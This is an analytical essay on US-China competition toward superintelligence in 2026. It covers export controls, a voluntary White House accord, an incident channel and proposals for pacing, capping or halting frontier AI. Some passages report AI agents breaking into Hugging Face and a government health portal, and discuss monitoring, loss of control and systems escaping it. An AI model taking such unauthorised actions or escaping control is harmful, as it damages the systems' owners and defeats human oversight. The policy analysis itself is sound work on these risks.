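*Winning the Race* (2025), the AI plan that the White House published that July, opens with a statement by President Trump that national security requires the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Eight months earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The White House plan relies on private companies instead.

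Trump still describes AI as a race that somebody will win. On 20 November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence". In September, Trump ordered government agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An official who talks about the "SI race" may therefore mean any kind of AI, so the phrase is poor evidence that the government is trying to build a system far more capable than people.

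Trump has also refused to slow the technology down. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he asked American companies to keep going so that they would stay ahead of China, and that he wrote before his September summit with Xi Jinping that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November he said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. He was weighing safety against profit and the lead over China, as in ordinary risk management.

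He has accepted some checks. In June 2026 he issued an order on the review of frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

### Export controls and their exceptions

American companies design the best chips for training AI, and the United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022. The controls slow a rival without limiting American developers.

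The US government has since made exceptions. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the chipmaker AMD had licences to ship some of its MI308 chips to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15% on the sales. The same week, lawmakers left out of a defence bill a measure that would have limited Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. A few days later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers for 25% of the revenue. The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

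Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted this too. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

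The American government seems to treat AI as a contest for markets and military strength. It probably wouldn't sell China good chips in exchange for a quarter of the revenue if it were convinced that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, nor would it be likely to urge its companies to keep going if it were convinced that losing control of AI could kill everyone. Supporters of the chip sales reply that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones. That argument looks weaker now that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds up its own industry.

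### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing the United States has to a national safety standard for frontier AI. Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
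2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor.

The first layer covers the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the third gives outsiders a role they had mostly lacked. But the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

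Business Standard points out that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor, so two companies could both comply while testing for different things. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports to the board of the company that wants to release the model. The accord also sets no capability level at which a company must stop, and in Gan's model it does not change the speed of the race.

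The signatories of the four-point AI accord between Trump and industry leaders agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" for now, but the signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

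### What China is aiming for

American leaders usually defend rapid AI development by pointing to China, so it matters whether China is trying to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that it is. He warned that American talk of a race to superintelligence could help to start one.

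Chinese policy documents offer considerable support for Ding's view that countries gain most by spreading a technology. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that the country's AI development should focus on applications and that China needed systems for detecting risks and responding to emergencies. That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which set targets for how widely people use AI, not how capable it becomes. They aim for more than 70% take-up of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

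Some evidence also counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading. A 2017 State Council plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI, and the following month the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. Some Chinese companies are more explicit. DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. These companies are private, but the Chinese state can support or direct them if it decides the goal matters.

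The armed forces have their own reasons to want better AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the broadcaster VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. This race for speed in battle does not require superintelligence. Published plans would also not reveal a secret programme like the Soviet one for biological weapons.

China's small orders for the H200 can support either side. A government that expected superintelligence within a couple of years would probably want every good chip it could get, so the small orders suggest that China is in less of a hurry. But a government that expected a long race might accept some delay to free itself from American controls. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to another VOA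 report.

The documents suggest that Beijing's main public priority, at least until 2025, was probably to put AI to use. They do not show that it would hold back if superintelligence seemed within reach. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the present, the United States is hurrying to beat a rival that has not entered the same race. That could start the race he warned about, because China can see the American effort and may decide to match it.

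### From trade talks to an incident channel

The American and Chinese governments began to talk about AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said they would draw up a protocol on best practices, partly to keep the most capable models away from non-state groups. He added that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think they would be happening if China were far in front, according to Insider.gr's *Μπέσεντ*. On that view, a government might stop cooperating if it began to fall behind.

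China and the United States held their first formal dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制* reported that the American trade representative said afterwards that the AI discussion had not touched on export controls, the policy by which the United States most directly tries to slow China down.

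Trump and Xi approved the results in Washington a few days later. Both governments published nearly the same text, which is quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They said they would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term super intelligence where the Chinese text uses AI.

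Such a channel could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal as well as Hugging Face. If American agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing could easily think it was deliberate. But neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably appoint technical staff to do it.

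The channel would also have been too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its agents only afterwards.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went further and said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests would make both countries' models safer without requiring either country to slow down, though a good test can also help a rival improve its product.

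### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua and carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention weapons. At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must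 stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The leaders could put a shared principle in writing that day, so the lack of a text on military AI is a reason to doubt how firm the understanding is.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to a narrower version, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described a rule for all major operations, which would be a real extension if both governments accepted it. But Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Verification would be very hard, since an inspector cannot easily tell from looking at a drone whether a person approved its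 target. Both armed forces also want the speed that AI gives them. Seven weeks before the summit, the American defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Even a firm agreement limiting what armies let AI do would deal with only part of the danger. It could prevent a war that starts by mistake, but a company could still train a system that escapes control before any army has used it.

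The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no result seems to have become public by early December. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time that month, at the G20 summit in Miami. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

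Shared danger has therefore led the two governments to agree to communicate about incidents. They have not agreed to limit how capable an AI may become, how much computing power a developer may use or how fast anyone may proceed. An agreement to communicate can come before limits, as it did when Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests less than two months later, but the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened them both.

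### Congress after the elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. AP lists proposals before lawmakers, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Some Republicans have also introduced bills to slow AI down.

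Lawmakers have not agreed which of these ideas to pass, or whether a federal law should override existing state laws. In March the White House published its own proposals, which, according to AP, cover child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not loss of control. Trump can also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Mandatory incident reporting may have the best chance, because it costs companies little and the channel with China would need those reports anyway.

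### What people tell pollsters

In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". That question involved no trade-off, whereas Gallup offered one when it surveyed about 3,100 American adults in April and May 2025. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. But the mention of "data security" may have attracted people who worry about privacy and have never thought about extinction.

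The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. This figure combines people who want proof first with people who want a ban, and the institute chose the wording. Still, three differently worded polls all found a majority for caution.

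In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the general population. The question was also about everyday products, and someone who likes a translation app may still oppose superintelligence. We therefore cannot infer from the result whether Chinese people would support limiting superintelligence.

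American opinion has so far changed federal policy very little. Trump signed a voluntary accord in the same month as the AP poll, but the accord followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents and public warnings from the companies' executives, so it is unclear how much the polls contributed. States have responded more, and several have passed their own AI laws. The elections may change federal policy, although voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. The original movement drew about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, five and a half years before the missile treaty of 1987. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their progress suggest that the new campaign may have less time than that.

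## Proposals for steering the race

Irreplaceable calls for halting all frontier development, the most drastic of several proposals for changing the race. Others would slow the race, divide the gains from winning it, or make coming second less frightening. The proposals also differ in who would benefit from the AI that companies eventually build.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles, which UA.News and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe in some detail:

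1. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, not only before selling it. They would also report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and national-security dangers and for loss of control. A regulator could block a model that failed.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
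4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones.
5. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safeguards had improved too. An agency would set the thresholds.

The fourth principle would slow the feedback loop that could widen a small lead. Companies could still use the new model for safety and security research during the wait, and the agency could make the wait much longer.

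Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI will reach the capabilities he fears after six more generations of Claude models. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would then add at most 12 weeks, and the legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also thinks the waiting periods are too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei can reply that the agency could extend the wait and that the fifth principle could stop a dangerous model. But the plan's strictness would then depend on the agency, and he does not propose specific thresholds.

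A regulator with that much power worries people who oppose any slowdown. Dean Ball, who helped draft the White House's 2025 AI plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of AI are too varied for one licensing body to handle and that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. Amodei's proposal to use several licensed testers would partly address these objections, as would letting states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones.

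Critics also doubt that Anthropic will fight for such a law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI told followers that the company's lobbyists had so far promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it. The simplest test of Amodei's sincerity is whether the company supports a bill that contains his five principles.

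Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but probably not the 67 needed to override a veto. Congress could instead attach popular measures to bills that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep their profits, and most people would benefit as customers or through lower risk. People harmed by AI could still sue, because companies that complied with the new rules would remain liable for carelessness.

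### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman would limit capability directly. In OpenAI's proposal, developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and raise the limit as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a company must show that its safeguards are good enough. At the first threshold, the main question is whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

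A limit of this kind would give followers time to catch up. If nobody may go beyond a certain level, the leader has to wait there, and its lead shrinks until the developers agree to raise the limit.

OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. But perplexities aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into different units. One model might treat a word as a single unit and give it a probability of one quarter, while another splits the word into two parts and gives each a probability of one half. Both give the whole word the same probability, yet their perplexities are 4 and 2. Laboratories could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character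 on the same text. A harder problem is that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Diario TI also notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI answers that the idea is at an early stage, and that publishing its own perplexity figures is a first step towards a common measure. Amodei welcomed that step. But without government enforcement, the limit would be weakest when a company most wanted to break it. OpenAI hopes that many companies will succeed under shared standards, which would spread the profits more widely than if one company won. It doesn't propose a share for people who neither own nor work for those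 companies.

### A cap on risk

Limits on speed and capability limit risk indirectly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the employees' letter, proposes that the government eventually cap risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company's activities would create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, and a company whose average exceeded the cap would have to slow down or add safeguards.

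The AI Futures Project gives a cap of 1% a month as an example. With three companies each at that level, the total risk would reach 40% after about 17 months, compared with the 75% the project assumes for a takeoff at full speed. American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and it applies to all of humanity instead of one aircraft. The project admits that the cap is enormously high but thinks even this level might be hard to reach while staying ahead of China.

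One advantage of a risk cap over a fixed delay is that a company could go faster if it became safer. It might choose a less efficient design that people can inspect more easily, or stop using a model it had caught misbehaving. But nobody knows how to measure the risk. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, their simple average is 1.2% and the company is over the cap. If the third assessor agreed with the second instead, the average would be 0.4%. Companies would therefore fight over who assesses them, and a government could punish a company it disliked by choosing pessimistic assessors.

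Two of the project's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, later raised a similar objection to Amodei's plan. According to Common Dreams, they argued that scientists cannot reliably judge the future dangers of a particular model, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

The AI Futures Project would start with rules that are easier to check. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. It would have to publish the safety research, where rivals could read it, so it would gain little by disguising capability work as safety work. Another rule would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which is at least three times as long as Amodei's starting figure. The public would then usually have access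 to a model before the company used it to help build its successor. The 70% rule would also share the benefits of existing AI more widely than a race does, because more computing power would go to customers.

### A halt by treaty

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute replied that Alibaba had announced investments of over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, and that stopping would hand China an enormous advantage. This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker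 one to a prohibition that also binds China, provided each country can tell whether the other is complying.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply only to the United States. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

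The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 used in 2022. Countries would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing AI models.

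Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations, while a hidden group of 1,600 would need less than three weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to find sites much smaller than the data centres that leading companies use today. Better training methods would make the limit harder to enforce. If the number of calculations needed to reach the same capability fell by two-thirds each year, a permitted run would achieve after three years what once took 27 times as many calculations. The draft therefore also restricts research into such methods, a restriction that would be harder to police and would limit scientists' freedom.

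A successful halt would lower the risk for everyone, including people in countries without AI companies. Sick people who might have gained from superintelligence would bear much of the burden, although researchers could still develop specialised medical AI.

### What inspectors can check

A limit on training depends on knowing who has the chips, where they are and what they are being used for. The table lists ways of finding out. None has yet supported an agreement on AI between rival states.

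| What to check | Method | What is possible today |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers and location signals | Counting new chips is feasible because few companies make them, but smuggled chips are harder to trace |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | Very large sites are hard to hide, but small ones can look like ordinary buildings |
| Training runs | Computing records and repeated samples of the training | Researchers have proposed methods, but rival states have not tested them on frontier models |
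| Research methods | Interviews, whistleblowers and evaluators inside companies | Some companies admit evaluators, but no method can rule out secret research |

One simple way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted computer send it a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. According to The Business Times, one of three export-control bills that Amodei and OpenAI support would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad. The bill is meant to keep chips away from China, but the same tracking could help verify a treaty.

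It is harder to find out what a chip is doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save the state of the model they were training, and the company would record its training data and settings. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched. Inspectors would also need to account for every large group of chips, since a company could otherwise train an illegal model on undeclared ones.

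Even an honest record can be hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could meet a minimum for serving customers while collecting its models' answers to train a stronger model. It would therefore forbid companies to train on customer data or buy data generated by outside AI. Auditors inside the company, whistleblowers and heavy penalties would enforce the ban. American companies might accept such auditors under American law, but neither China nor the United States would readily give the other's auditors the access of employees. Chips and large data centres are therefore a more realistic subject for a first agreement than research methods.

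### Sharing the prize

A race also slows if winning it is worth less. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. For example, a clause might cover 20% of profits above 1% of the world's economic output. That output is now about $120 trillion a year, so the clause would apply to profits above $1.2 trillion, and a company that earned $2.4 trillion would owe $240 billion. The promise is cheap now because most companies will never earn that much.

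Such a clause would spread the benefits widely, but whether it slows the race depends on who gets the money. In RAND's game with the earlier values, the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2, and racing brings an extra 1.6. With a shared danger of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The last column shows what happens if the winner must give the loser 2.

| Outcome for one country | Winner keeps 10, loser gets 2 | Winner keeps 8, loser gets 4 |
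|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Both race | 5 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | 3.4 | 4.2 |

After the transfer, a country does better by holding back if its rival does too (6 against 5.8), so the game becomes a coordination game. Racing is still better against a rival that races (5 against 4.2), and holding back is the better choice only if a country is more than 80% confident that its rival will do the same. If the winner gave the 2 to the rest of the world instead, racing alone would be worth 5.2 and mutual restraint only 5, so the prisoner's dilemma would remain. Sharing with a rival does more because it raises the loser's payoff as well as lowering the winner's.

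Tan also finds that sharing the prize can remove the "suicide region", in which developers deploy an AGI even though they expect a loss. In the earlier example with a catastrophe of 40, that region covered prizes from 5 to 15. Promising the follower a third of the prize would be enough to remove it. With a catastrophe of 400, the share would have to be almost half.

A winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share its profits as promised. Companies could reduce this problem by exchanging shares before anyone has won, while courts can still enforce ownership. A small holding may not change much, though. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 and continued to compete with it. Promises about future profits are also almost as vulnerable to commercial pressure as promises about safety. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything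 more going to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead.

### Making the developer pay

Liability would raise the expected cost of racing. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model, but damages would not, because only the developer that deployed the AGI would owe them. With a 20% chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 40 for each side, a liability of 80 adds an expected cost of 16. This raises the smallest prize worth racing for from 5 to 25, which is also the prize at which deployment becomes worthwhile if the developer counts both sides' losses.

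Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* explains that liability is less convincing for extinction because insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the damage afterwards. Shareholders also lose no more than they invested, however much harm their company does. Tan replies that liability deters developers before they deploy, and that the same alignment failures can cause both survivable disasters and extinction. A company that fears lawsuits over the smaller disasters may therefore prevent some of the larger ones.

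The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies extra damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a thousand smaller accidents of the same kind occur for every one that would kill everyone. At $7 million a life, eight billion deaths would cost $56 quadrillion, so each smaller accident would carry a charge of $56 trillion, which no company could pay. Liability can make developers more careful about accidents that leave them in business, and it compensates victims who would otherwise get nothing from AI. But liability alone cannot make companies pay for the full risk of extinction, which is one reason Amodei wants regulation as well as existing liability law.

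### One project instead of several

A joint project would end the race by having the competitors build the technology together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an international institution that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would pool their money and experts, and ban such work everywhere else. The project could pause for safety research without a rival overtaking it, and would share its results among its members.

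An international project would need the same verification as a treaty halt, because a secret national programme could overtake it. The Baruch Plan failed over similar problems. An international project might also be bad at research. Ball asks whether a state-run project in the United States could employ the foreign nationals who make up as much as half of the research staff at leading laboratories. An international project would have less trouble hiring them, though governments might worry more about spies.

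A more serious danger is that whoever ran the project would control the only superintelligence. Members could divide the computing hardware among several countries and require a large majority to approve any use of the AI. This might prevent one country from seizing power, but it would not protect the rest of the world from a group of members that agreed to dominate it. Countries outside the project would need a legal right to some of the benefits, because they would have lost the option of building a superintelligence themselves.

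### Sabotage and resilience

If rivals cannot agree to hold back, they might still deter each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would disable the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each side would expect this, so neither would try to gain dominance. The paper argues that states can already do enough damage for deterrence to work, and recommends agreeing on what would trigger an attack and building data centres far from cities.

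The threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. In the first version of the game above, racing alone is worth 6.6 and mutual restraint 6. If sabotage would leave the racer with 4, a chance of sabotage above 23% makes restraint the better choice against a restrained rival. But this works only if the rival can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research. If it might attack a restrained project by mistake, restraint loses value too. An attack could also come too late, since bombs destroy chips but not copies of a model stored elsewhere.

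Katzke and Futerman see the same attacks as a reason not to race, because they could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the danger exists anyway, so governments should make it more predictable. That is a reasonable argument for discussing red lines, but not for relying on sabotage, especially when leaders would have only days to interpret ambiguous intelligence. Successful deterrence would prevent one country from taking everything but would leave open how to share what AI produced.

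RAND's Rideout strategy instead aims to reduce the fear of losing. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the nuclear rivalry, which became more stable when well-protected missiles gave each side less reason to strike first. The strategy does not limit the pace of AI development. But if better defences raised the loser's payoff in RAND's game from 2 to 6, the gain from racing would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, as it did when the winner shared the prize.

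Rideout might reduce the risk of extinction, but it would not save people from a superintelligence that had already escaped. Stronger computer defences might help to contain an AI agent of moderate ability, and less fear of a rival would leave more time for safety. Rideout's direct benefits would go to the United States, although other countries could copy many of the defences.

### The case for racing on

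Amodei wants to slow AI development but stay ahead. In his September essay, he argued that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. A careful developer with a lead can give up some of that lead to work on safety, and a democracy may be less likely to use AI to dominate others. A halt that other countries ignored might only let a careless developer take the lead from a careful one.

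Amodei's plan therefore combines slower development at home with measures to hold China back. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants democracies to agree on common standards and the United States to seek coordination with authoritarian states. The three export-control bills would track chips, restrict chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Amodei also wants to stop Chinese users from renting computing power in foreign data centres.

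A country with a lead can slow down substantially for a while before its rival catches up. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half. If China keeps its pace, it catches up after 18 months. If half of its progress comes from copying or stealing American work, its speed falls by a quarter and it needs 36 months. The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning to argue that the United States should start pacing AI development before it has a treaty. The United States would relax its limits if China accelerated and tighten them if China adopted similar ones. This is an attractive compromise, although export controls could persuade China that the slowdown was meant to keep it behind.

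Amodei's argument is less convincing against a pause that includes everyone. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support one if China and all other relevant developers took part. Such a pause would mostly remove the fear of authoritarian states, leaving his other two reasons against pausing: the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could do so safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out in time.

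Supporters of racing are right, however, that global controls could concentrate power. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI for security reasons, and warns that intelligence agencies or political appointees could end up controlling it. Continuing the race may also concentrate power if one company or state wins. Even if the winner were a careful developer, everyone else's share of the benefits would depend on its generosity or on laws it still had to obey. In both cases, limits on the people in charge matter as much as limits on the AI. Leicht favours security measures that distribute some of the power, and a treaty could do this by letting several countries inspect one another without giving any of them control of the technology.

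Preparing to slow down requires giving up much less than slowing down does. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that anyone who admits that restraint might become necessary for survival, but opposes it in every case, has accepted that "our plan is to die". It recommends "building the brakes" now, so that people can use them if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Tim Fist and Saif Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, similarly want measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Testing ways to track chips and check training runs would be one such measure. A careful leader would need these methods too, because it could not safely slow down without knowing how quickly its rivals were catching up.
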